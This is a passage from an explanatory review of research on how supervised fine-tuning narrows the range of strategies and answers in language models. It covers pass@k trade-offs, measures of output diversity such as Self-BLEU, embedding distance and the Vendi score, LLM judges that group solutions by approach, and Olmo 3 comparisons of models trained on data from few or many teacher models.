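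*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where a loss of variety on problems the model had solved spread to problems it had not. Reinforcement learning uses a different training signal from imitation, but in both cases the model uses the same weights for all problems.

### Which answer to give, and how to write it

Developers usually fine-tune a base model because it writes poor responses, not because they object to its choice of strategy. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate the two by factoring the distribution of the fine-tuning data. For a countable set of strategies z, their formula becomes

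P*(y | x) = Σ R*(z | x) Q*(y | x, z)

R* gives the probability of each kind of answer, and Q* gives the probability of a particular text given that kind. Ordinary fine-tuning trains both together. If each response y to a prompt x uses exactly one strategy z, then −log π(y | x) = −log π(z | x) − log π(y | x, z), so a well-written circle solution teaches the model to write better and, through the first term, to choose the circle more often. Springer and colleagues argue that the ideal target would combine Q* with R, the wider distribution over kinds of answer from pretraining. They designed annotation-anchored training to approximate this target.

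The factorisation also shows a problem that fixing R would not solve. If no demonstrator used symmetry, the data contain no symmetry arguments, so the model has to learn how to write one well from solutions that use other methods.

Springer and colleagues tested the idea on stories instead of mathematics. They asked models to continue "Once upon a time" and had another language model label each story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as its location, genre and main character. They measured variety as the average entropy of the labels. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion.

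As model size increased, base models produced more varied stories and tuned models produced less varied ones, so the gap between them widened. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, increased variety but did not close the gap. The only exception to the decline among tuned models was Llama 3, whose variety stayed roughly constant with size when it wrote several stories at once.

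These comparisons are correlational, because the developers of the tuned models had also applied preference tuning and may have varied their recipes with model size. The models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves avoid this problem, because they differ from their base models only by one pass of supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 examples. Entropy fell from 8.24 to 6.86 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, from 8.47 to 6.64 for the one with 1 billion, and from 8.56 to 6.88 for the one with 2.5 billion. Fine-tuning reduced variety at every size, but the trend with size is less clear here, since the 1-billion-parameter model had the largest drop.

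The researchers also found that models which fitted held-out fine-tuning data more closely told less varied stories. This is a correlation between two results of training, but it matches the derivation's prediction for narrow data and may explain why larger models, which fit more closely, lose more variety. Variety also fell as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. This evidence is stronger because the researchers chose that number, but more examples in a single pass also mean more training steps, so either could have caused the drop.

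This is consistent with Skobelev and Fithian's finding that more data helps, provided that the fine-tuning data were less varied than the base model's stories. In both cases, more data brings the model closer to the pool.

To test causation, Springer and colleagues built training sets from SimpleStories, a collection of two million synthetic stories labelled by topic and narrator's persona. They kept each set at about 200,000 stories and varied the number of topics (5, 14 or 48, evenly spread) or personas (8, 12 or 23). After ordinary fine-tuning, the 2.5-billion-parameter model produced more varied stories when its training set was more varied. This is good evidence that narrow data causes narrow output, but the result may not fully apply to solution methods, because an unused topic might be easier for a model to recover than an unused proof technique.

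### What happens as training continues

The derivation assumed enough data to estimate the pool's average for each prompt. Real datasets usually have one response per prompt, so q equals 1 for that response even if the pool is varied. Early in training, the model cannot fit each response separately, so it learns patterns shared across similar prompts, which moves it towards the pool's average. After several passes over the same data, it can start to memorise individual responses and assign them too much probability.

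Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, measured the consequences by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 on 12,000 problems from MATH and testing it on 500 others. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Passes over the data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
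| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would keep training, even though the results in the other columns get worse. The more attempts the user can make, the sooner this decline starts. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that the model gave more and more probability to its most likely answer to each test problem, and that only a small share of these confident answers were correct. Further training on the easiest problems was the first to hurt performance with many attempts, and it was already doing so near the end of the first pass through the training data.

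They explain the trade-off with two problems and two models. One model always solves the first problem and never the second, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. The other has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. It scores 10% with one attempt, overtakes the first model at seven, and approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

This experiment isolates a cause of collapse that has little to do with who the demonstrators were. Each problem had a single correct answer and the model wrote no reasoning, so the dataset could not have left out a valid strategy, and a wider pool of demonstrators would not have helped. When a fine-tuned model loses variety, some of the loss may come from this kind of overconfidence, and comparing the model with its base version does not show how much.

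Full solutions show a similar pattern. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over 30,000 reworded GSM8K and MATH problems with solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 rose throughout training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked well before the end.

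They measured the share of distinct final answers in Gemma's solutions to the GSM8K test problems, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and how close the solutions were in meaning. Variety fell on all three measures, and most of the probability went to a single line of reasoning for each problem. The sequence of operations is the closest of the three to a measure of strategy because it ignores wording. But it also counts wrong solutions, so part of the fall may come from the model making fewer mistakes.

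Dang and colleagues relate the decline to how success is spread over problems. Let ρ be the chance that one attempt solves a given problem. They prove that, for k of at least 2, average pass@k is at most

1 − (E[1 − ρ]² + Var(ρ))^(k/2)

where E and Var are the mean and variance over the test problems. Training lowers the average error, E[1 − ρ], which raises the limit, but it also increases the variance, which lowers it. If every problem has ρ = 0.5, pass@4 is 0.94. If half the problems have ρ = 0.9 and the rest 0.1, pass@1 is still 0.5 but pass@4 is only 0.67. Gemma moved towards the second situation, with problems that it solved nearly always or nearly never. A model that commits to one approach per problem would produce that pattern, although so would one that commits to one final answer.

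The effect was milder in a more realistic setting. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over OpenThoughts-114k, a set of mathematics, science and programming questions answered by a single teacher, DeepSeek-R1. On 30 competition problems, the model's answers became less varied, but pass@16 and pass@32 kept improving, though more slowly than before.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes the general claim. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose together with pass@1. But this evidence comes from a different training stage than imitation and covers only a few attempts per problem. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that even pass@16 improved until the second pass through the training data.

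### A test on six larger models

Most of the models above are small or specialised. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) note in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that few researchers had formally tested the loss of variety more widely. They fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, an instruction dataset whose responses all came from one OpenAI model. Three of the six, Mistral-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Pythia-12B, had only been pretrained.

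The tests were story continuations and short instructions with constraints. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured variety with Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much responses to the same prompt overlap in words and phrases. A higher score means less variety.

| Model | Stories, before | Stories, after | Instructions, before | Instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
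| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Overlap rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons, typically doubling on stories and more than tripling on instructions. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on stories, which Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute to earlier training by the model's developers that had left it trying to reason step by step even when asked for a story. According to a language-model judge, fine-tuning also improved quality in all twelve comparisons, with Mistral's stories going from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5. The improvement accompanied the increase in uniformity and may have resulted from it.

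The models started with quite different Self-BLEU scores and ended up with very similar ones after fine-tuning, 22 to 25 on stories and 36 to 47 on instructions, as one would expect if they were all approaching the same pool. But Self-BLEU cannot distinguish lost ideas from standardised wording. Klypa and Cherednichenko also fine-tuned on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, to check their comparison of training losses, not to measure the effect of a different pool.

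Klypa and Cherednichenko divide the loss into "forgetting" and "ignorance". Forgetting is the erosion of what the model learned in pretraining, as happens to symmetry in the toy model. Ignorance occurs when the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data in favour of common ones. Diversity in the pool is therefore necessary but not always enough, because a strategy used by 2% of demonstrators could still disappear, even though the loss is mode-covering and its exact minimum would preserve the strategy.

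Their evidence for the diagnosis is indirect. They tried one loss designed to limit forgetting and another that gives more weight to examples the model finds unlikely. Each kept outputs more varied than the standard loss did, and combining them increased variety further. But a loss that keeps a model from becoming confident would probably increase variety regardless of what had reduced it, so these results don't establish how much each cause contributes.

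### What slows the loss

Stopping training early is the simplest protection. With 256 attempts per problem, Llama 3 did best after a single pass over the MATH problems, but its first-attempt accuracy was lowest at that point. Dang and colleagues found the same tradeoff, and report that averaging the weights of an early and a late version of the model largely avoids it. A single pass is not always enough protection. Springer and colleagues made only one, over nearly a million examples, and still saw a large drop.

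Smaller updates help only if the total change is smaller. In the toy model, ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1 lead to (0.66, 0.20, 0.14), almost the same result as one step at a rate of 1. Restricting which weights can change is not enough either. Klypa and Cherednichenko used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and overlap still tripled on short instructions.

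What the model learned in pretraining also matters, although breadth alone did not protect the larger Qwen and Llama models in the story tests. How much training changes the scores depends on the gap between the model and the data, so demonstrations of something the model already does have little effect. If the base model used the circle 90% of the time and the discriminant 6%, one step would remove about a seventh of the discriminant's probability, compared with two fifths in the original example. Demonstrations in a style or method that the base model rarely uses are therefore the most disruptive. Strategies are also less likely to be lost on prompts unlike those in the fine-tuning data, where K is small and the old probabilities change little.

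## Telling lost strategies from lost wording

Much of the evidence so far comes from scores that compare texts, such as Self-BLEU, and these can confuse wording with strategy. Consider three one-sentence summaries of arguments about the circle problem:

- A: "the discriminant must not be negative so s is at most 2"
- B: "a negative discriminant would leave no real x so 2 is the largest s"
- C: "the distance must not exceed the radius so s is at most 2"

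A and B make the same argument but share no pairs of adjacent words. A shares six such pairs with C, which makes a different argument.

### Scores based on wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The distinct-n score of a set of outputs is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. A and B together contain 24 two-word runs, all different, so their distinct-2 score is 1. A and C contain 23, of which 17 are different, so they score 0.74. By this measure, A and B are the more varied pair, even though both are discriminant arguments.

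The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) describes Self-BLEU, which measures overlap directly. It compares each output with all the others using BLEU, a score for shared n-grams, and averages the results. Self-BLEU makes the same mistake with these sentences.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compared diversity scores on sets of texts with high and low variety of content. Distinct-n failed to separate the two kinds of set. Human judges separated them substantially better than any automatic score, including those based on neural networks.

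### Embeddings and the Vendi score

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and should give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A common measure of a set's diversity is the average cosine distance over all pairs of texts, where cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This reduces the dependence on wording, since a good embedding model gives synonyms similar vectors. But all correct solutions to the circle problem are about the same circle and reach the same answer, so their vectors are similar whatever the strategy.

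Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning. A score that used the same embedding model but matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. A single vector for a whole answer seems to lose detail, which matters for proofs because the difference between two of them may lie in one or two lines.

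Average distance also rises more slowly as the number of strategies grows. If a large set is split equally among m strategies with nothing in common, the average distance is 1 − 1/m. Going from one strategy to two raises it from 0 to 0.5, but going from three to four raises it only from 0.67 to 0.75.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposed a score without this problem. Its input is an n × n matrix K of similarities between n outputs, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. The eigenvalues λ of K/n are never negative and add up to one, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λ log λ).

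Suppose five of ten solutions use the circle and five use the discriminant, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. K/10 then has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and eight of zero, which gives a Vendi score of 2. If the split is eight to two, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score drops to 1.65. The score is an effective number of different solutions, with rare ones counting for less.

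Real similarities are rarely 0 or 1, and this can make the score misleading.

| Ten solutions | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy, identical text | 0 | 1.00 |
| Two strategies, five each, nothing in common | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| Two strategies, eight and two, nothing in common | 0.36 | 1.65 |
| Two strategies, five each, similarity 0.8 between them | 0.11 | 1.38 |
| One strategy, similarity 0.8 between any two solutions | 0.20 | 2.38 |

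The fourth row has two strategies that share most of their text. The last row has one strategy in ten wordings, yet by both scores it is more varied than the fourth. Its Vendi score also depends on sample size and would be 2.85 for twenty such solutions, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers of solutions.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets whose variety they controlled. They changed the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. They advise against average pairwise distance, the most common choice, because several alternatives, including the Vendi score, did better. But the texts were Wikipedia sentences and the categories were topics. The results also depended on the embedding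 model, and one trained to represent style could not capture variety in topic. A better measure will therefore not help detect lost strategies if the embedding does not represent the differences between them.

### Distances between programs

For code, researchers can compare structure instead of words. A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, with nodes for elements such as loops, assignments and function calls. As *TIDE* (2026) explains, tree edit distance is the lowest total weight of the node insertions, deletions and renamings needed to turn one tree into another. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) averages this distance over pairs of programs to measure their variety.

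The distance can ignore superficial features such as variable names, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. Rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop takes several edits and leaves the method unchanged. In a Python program that explores a graph, the much smaller edit of replacing pop(0) with pop() can turn breadth-first search into depth-first search, because the program now takes the newest item on its list instead of the oldest.

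*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared two automatic measures with the combined judgement of six language models on 100 pairs of programs. It used AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a random pair of different programs as further apart than a random pair of similar ones, so guessing scores 0.5. An embedding model for code scored 0.71, and a measure based on how a program's statements depend on one another scored 0.66.

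They then trained the embedding model on judged pairs, which raised its AUC against the six models' judgments from 0.69 to 0.73 in a separate evaluation, and used it to calculate Vendi scores. Human solutions to their test problems averaged 14.3, while fifty samples from the most varied of 24 models scored 4.8. The gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in algorithms. But with an AUC of 0.73, some of it could come from human programmers' varied coding habits, and a score of 14.3 doesn't mean that people used fourteen algorithms.

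### Asking a judge to group solutions

A judge, usually a language model, reads several solutions to a problem and groups those that use the same strategy. Researchers can count the groups or also account for their sizes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses entropy to turn group sizes into an effective number of groups. Of the six triangle solutions from the first section, four used the bisector formula, one used Stewart's theorem and one used the law of cosines, so the effective number is 2.38. The ten rewordings in the table happen to have a Vendi score of 2.38 too.

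The result depends on how the judge is told to distinguish strategies. The prompt in *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) tells the judge to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct, ignoring differences in sub-steps. The prompt in *Poly-EPO* (2026) also considers the techniques used at key intermediate steps. Since all six triangle solutions start with the angle bisector theorem, the first prompt might produce one group and the second three. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) instead has the judge give scores from 0 to 10, based partly on differences in step order, which can change even when the strategy doesn't. A count of strategies is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's instructions and some check against human opinion.

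### Why correct answers need a separate score

Wrong answers can vary widely. Suppose a base model solves the circle problem correctly in eight of sixteen attempts, always with the circle, and makes a different mistake in each of the other eight. After fine-tuning, all sixteen solutions are correct, twelve by the circle and four by the discriminant. A diversity score for all outputs would probably fall, although the number of valid strategies has risen from one to two.

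Counting only outputs with the right final answer avoids most of this problem, but their reasoning can still be wrong. The judge in *Poly-EPO* puts spurious solutions into their own group, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also reports variety among only the responses that pass a separate check of their reasoning.

A model's diversity score can also depend on how many correct solutions it produces. In *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models with more varied solutions tended to be more accurate in five of six comparisons. They measured variety by text edit distance for mazes and by embeddings for mathematics and programming, and compared equal numbers of correct solutions. When a model had too few, they added copies to reach the required number, and when it had none, they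 gave it a diversity score of zero. A less accurate model therefore gets a lower diversity score partly because it has fewer correct solutions, which could explain some of the correlation.

Another option is to keep only problems that every model solves often enough. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the hardest problems, where a second strategy may be most useful.

### A test against human judgement

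Lee and colleagues tested the standard scores against human labels of whether two solutions took different approaches, as defined in the first section (a difference in tools, setup or viewpoint). They chose 20 problems from MATH and four pairs of correct solutions to each, two pairs with the same approach and two with different approaches. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, labelled the 80 pairs, with two independent labels for each pair.

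The two labels agreed for 80% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. So even people with a written definition often disagree about what counts as a different approach, at least in some subjects.

Lee and colleagues settled the annotators' disagreements themselves, then compared the resulting labels with those of GPT-5.2, acting as a judge. GPT-5.2 matched 85% of the labels overall and got only two wrong among the 64 pairs on which the annotators agreed. This implies that it disagreed with the researchers on about ten of the 16 disputed pairs, so its decisions on borderline cases deserve little confidence. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also matched 85% overall but made about seven errors on the 64 agreed pairs.

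Early versions of the prompt made the judge separate solutions that differed only in notation or checking steps. The final version includes an instruction to merge groups when in doubt, which may make the judge miss some real differences.

Lee and colleagues used 469 MATH problems to compare scores on a larger scale. These problems had passed the filter described in the first section, which selects problems with several workable approaches. People had labelled 50 problems to test the filter's final judge. Of those it accepted, 96% did have enough distinct approaches, and it correctly identified 87% of all the problems that did.

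They then sampled 32 solutions to each problem from each of three base models and had the judge group the correct ones by approach. From these groups they built pairs of four-solution sets, with one set covering exactly one more approach than the other. A good measure of variety should score the set with more approaches higher. The pairs form three tiers, which compare one approach with two, two with three, and three with four.

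Standard scores did well in the first tier and much worse in the other two. This was true of n-gram distance, Self-BLEU, embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and Reasoning Path Divergence, which compares summaries of the solutions' steps. The pattern held with other embedding models, with sets of six solutions, and on problems from OlympiadBench.

Arithmetic may explain part of the drop. A set of four solutions contains six pairs. None of the pairs differ in approach if all four solutions use the same one, four differ if the solutions are split evenly between two approaches, five differ with three approaches, and all six differ with four. The first tier therefore changes four pairs and each later tier changes only one, so an average over noisy distances would do worse in the later tiers even if each distance were fairly accurate. Lee and colleagues also tested individual pairs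 and found that the scores did about as well as in the first tier. They attribute the drop to the distances and not the averaging, but the arithmetic is a reason to think that both contribute.

In fine-tuning experiments, a standard score may therefore detect a drop from several strategies to one but could easily miss a drop from four to three.

### Shared setup and paraphrase

Lee and colleagues identify two reasons the distances are inaccurate. The first is scaffolding, the text that most correct solutions to a problem contain regardless of approach, such as the restated conditions and the boxed answer. They calculated, for every word in a solution, the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain it. The average share was 61% for the median problem. Both n-gram distance and embedding distance were much worse at separating approaches on problems with more of this shared text.

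The other reason is paraphrase. Local changes that kept the same approach, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, were enough to put solutions with the same approach further apart than the original solutions with different approaches. Changing the layout as well made little further difference.

Fine-tuning can change both the strategies a model uses and the way it words them. Demonstrations in a house style add scaffolding and reduce paraphrase, which makes a model's outputs look more alike even if it still uses every strategy. If the demonstrators all use one method but write in their own ways, the varied wording can hide the loss of strategies.

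### Coverage at N

Once a judge has grouped the correct solutions, the groups can show directly how many strategies a user is likely to see. Coverage at N is the expected number of distinct approaches among N correct samples. If M correct solutions fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, Lee and colleagues estimate it as

Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N)/C(M, N)]

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each term is the chance that at least one of N solutions picked at random comes from group i. The fraction has the same form as the one in the estimate of pass@k.

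For the triangle problem, M is 6 and the groups have sizes 4, 1 and 1. Three solutions picked at random must include the bisector formula, because only two solutions don't use it. Stewart's theorem and the law of cosines each have a 1 − C(5, 3)/C(6, 3) = 1 − 10/20 = 0.5 chance of being included. Coverage at 3 is therefore 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If each approach had two solutions, coverage would be 3 × (1 − 4/20) = 2.4, so the measure depends on how evenly a model uses its strategies as well as how many it uses.

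Lee and colleagues used N = 16 and drew 64 samples per problem at temperature 1. The base version of Qwen2.5-3B had an average coverage of 2.30 when GPT-5.2 grouped its solutions and 2.13 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between models therefore mean little unless the same judge grouped both sets of solutions.

Coverage measures only the strategies a model uses without special instructions. A strategy that makes up 1% of a model's correct solutions has only a 15% chance of appearing among sixteen of them, so it adds little more to coverage than one the model has lost. Naming the strategy in the prompt can help distinguish a rare strategy from a lost one. When Jangra and Muresan asked models to use an algorithmic paradigm that they did not use by default, the share of solutions that used it rose from 15% to 35%. The models could still use some of these strategies when asked,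 but in most cases naming the paradigm was not enough.

### Why pass@k cannot replace it

Pass@k depends only on how often a model is right, so it can rise even as strategies disappear. Suppose a base model solves a problem 5% of the time and spreads its correct solutions over three strategies. After training, it uses only one of them but succeeds 10% of the time, so pass@16 rises from 0.56 to 0.81. Lee and colleagues likewise saw pass@32 rise while coverage fell after reinforcement learning.

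Pass@k can also fall without a loss of strategies. In the earlier experiment where Llama 3 answered MATH problems without writing out its reasoning, pass@256 fell because the model became too confident in single answers. A fall in pass@k is a reason to look for lost strategies, but finding them requires grouping the correct solutions.

### What more approaches add to repeated sampling

In the experiment described in the first section, Lee and colleagues had a model solve each problem by several given approaches. They then built sets of sixteen solutions, divided equally among one, two or four approaches. Spreading the solutions over more approaches raised pass@16.

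They also tested two ways of picking one final answer, majority voting and best-of-N. Best-of-N uses a separate model to score each step, then picks the solution whose lowest-scoring step has the highest score. The table shows accuracy with sixteen solutions.

| Model and method | One approach | Two approaches | Four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, majority voting | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
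| Qwen2.5-3B, best-of-N | 67.0% | 70.9% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, majority voting | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-N | 46.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, majority voting | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, best-of-N | 72.6% | 76.3% | 78.8% |

Majority voting probably gains because errors made with different approaches are less likely to agree. Using more approaches can also reduce the number of samples needed. With Llama, at least one of eight solutions spread over four approaches was correct on 70.4% of problems, compared with 69.3% for sixteen solutions that all used one approach. The eight solutions also did better with GPT-4o-mini, but slightly worse with Qwen. When GPT-4o-mini came up with the approaches itself, using four improved majority voting by only 2.4 points, and the 1.2-point gain for best-of-N could be due to chance.

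An additional approach is also of limited use if the model can't carry it out. Lee and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions in each response. One copy's demonstrations used three approaches, and the other's presented a single approach in three formats. On problems where Qwen3-4B could already carry out several approaches, the first copy was 11.7 percentage points more accurate. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could do so, the difference was 3.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 7.5). Thirty problems are too few to rule out a useful gain, but the benefit was clearly larger when the model could already carry out the approaches.

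### Variety that suits the task

Which differences are useful depends on the task, so *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) defines a meaningful difference separately for each of eight kinds of task. Mathematical solutions should differ in strategy but not in the final answer, while stories should differ in elements such as plot and setting. For a factual question with one correct answer, no difference counts as useful variety. If two responses name different countries as the largest Spanish-speaking one, for example, at least one is wrong.

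They asked 11 people whether the responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Language-model judges that used the task-specific definitions correlated with the majority opinion at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. But the study left out mathematical problem solving because the annotators lacked the necessary skills, so the 80 pairs that Lee and colleagues labelled are better evidence about solution strategies.

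A diversity score that ignores the task can reward errors. Higher temperatures and general requests for different answers led models to give about two different answers to factual questions with only one correct answer, which would raise such a score.

In open-ended writing, where many kinds of difference are acceptable, whether diversity appears to rise or fall can depend on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared fifteen models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Newer models repeated themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured with whole-answer embeddings and rose by 9.6% when measured with sentence-by-sentence matching.

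The models also differed in size and design from year to year, so these trends can't show what effect fine-tuning or the choice of demonstrators had. They don't show whether the models came to use more or fewer strategies either. One of the largest increases in the distance between models, 169%, was in the stock phrases they use to end their answers.

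## What changes when a language model has few or many teachers

The ideal experiment would train two copies of a base model identically, except that one would learn from two teachers' demonstrations and the other from twenty, and then compare the variety of their answers. Olmo 3 allows a fairly close approximation. Its developers trained one 7-billion-parameter base model in several different ways and released a copy after each stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these copies on 15 tasks, including summarising news articles, solving mathematics problems, programming, writing stories and discussing contested topics. Each task had between 164 and 817 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times.

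### Three routes from one base model

Both the Think and Instruct models went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Think models had two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models learned from a similar number of examples (about 2.2 million), but these came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and had their reasoning traces removed. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

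The main measure of variety was the average embedding distance between a model's 16 answers to a prompt. The base model's average was 0.32, and the table shows how much variety each stage added or removed as a percentage of that figure.

| | Think (two teachers) | Instruct (several sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
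| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Fine-tuning on two teachers removed most of the Think models' variety at once. The Instruct models lost less at that stage but much more in preference tuning, and ended with slightly less variety than the Think models. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that preference tuning did little to the Think models because they had little variety left to lose. For both sets of models, the effective number of different answers, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

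The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but they improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety, so the 93% isn't evidence that developers could drop the demonstrations without losing accuracy.

When the final Think model wrote stories, a score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used more varied language to say more similar things. The 62% figure measures a loss of variety in meaning, not how many strategies disappeared.

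The gap between the two models also varies widely by task. After supervised fine-tuning, the Instruct model's responses were more varied than the Think model's on 13 of the 15 tasks, but five tasks account for almost three quarters of the average gap: the three summarisation tasks, TruthfulQA, and CRUXEval, in which the model predicts what a piece of code will output. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the two models' responses were almost equally varied.

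### Questions about values

A narrow range of answers seems most worrying where people legitimately disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, the final Think model's answers had 78% less variety than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues argue that two teachers cannot represent the range of views needed for such questions.

But the final Instruct model had also lost 78%. Right after supervised fine-tuning, the losses were already fairly close, at 75% for Think and 65% for Instruct. On WildBench, the other set of prompts in this category, the final Instruct model lost more than the final Think model (65% against 48%). These results show a large loss on value-laden questions but give little reason to attribute it to having only two teachers.

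The Think model also lost 79% of its variety on TruthfulQA, which Karouzos and colleagues discuss together with PRISM. But TruthfulQA's questions have correct answers, so a model loses nothing valuable when it stops producing a range of misconceptions.

Embedding distance doesn't show whether the missing answers expressed different opinions, so the researchers also used a classifier that predicts whether one text implies or contradicts another. A score above 1 means that a model's answers to the same prompt contradict one another on balance. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. Answers from Think, which had two teachers, contradicted one another more than answers from Instruct, which had several sources. The researchers could not determine whether this reflected a range of viewpoints or just incoherence.

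### Switching off the reasoning

The Think models reason at length before answering and the Instruct models don't, so the format itself could explain some of the difference. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting the Think models' responses with an empty reasoning block, which made them answer immediately. They report that variety did not recover on any task and conclude that training had built the loss into the models' weights.

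The results for individual tasks are more mixed. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance on TL;DR, which asks for summaries of online posts, doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It rose from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167 on the two sets of news articles. It hardly changed on the other 12 tasks taken together. The conclusion therefore holds for mathematics, programming and questions about values, but not for summaries.

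The variety that returned when the models could not reason first may have been of little use. On one of the news sets, the rate at which a language-model judge preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries fell by 48%. Accuracy also fell, by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems from MATH. The models had not learned to answer without reasoning first, so some of the new variety probably consisted of mistakes.

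### Did the number of teachers make the difference?

The 62% and 38% may not show the effects of having few and many teachers, because the two pools may have similar numbers of teachers. Karouzos and colleagues name three models as sources for the Instruct data, all from OpenAI, while the Think models' two teachers come from different companies. The Instruct data also included examples of calling external functions and had no reasoning traces, and either could affect variety.

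The starting points also differed, because the developers fine-tuned the Instruct model from the Think model, which had already learned from the two teachers, rather than from the base model. After training on the new data, the Instruct model recovered a median of 40% of the variety that the Think model had lost. This is some evidence that the data matter, but part of the recovery could come from retraining on any different data. Nobody knows how varied the Instruct model would have been if it had started from the base model.

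Another problem is that the researchers removed the reasoning traces before comparing answers, so they measured only the final write-up of a Think model's solution to the circle problem. If the model tried the discriminant in one trace and symmetry in another, but ended both with the same short explanation, the measure would show no variety. The Instruct and base models do their working in the visible answer, so the comparison is between different kinds of text, particularly for mathematics.

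The advantage of the broader sources did not last. At the end of training, the Think model was slightly more varied than the Instruct model on 11 of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply variety falls, but not the level it reaches. They still advise against using only one or two teachers when variety matters. Their evidence supports that advice much more strongly for developers who stop after supervised fine-tuning than for those who continue to the later stages.

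### Were the lost answers simply wrong?

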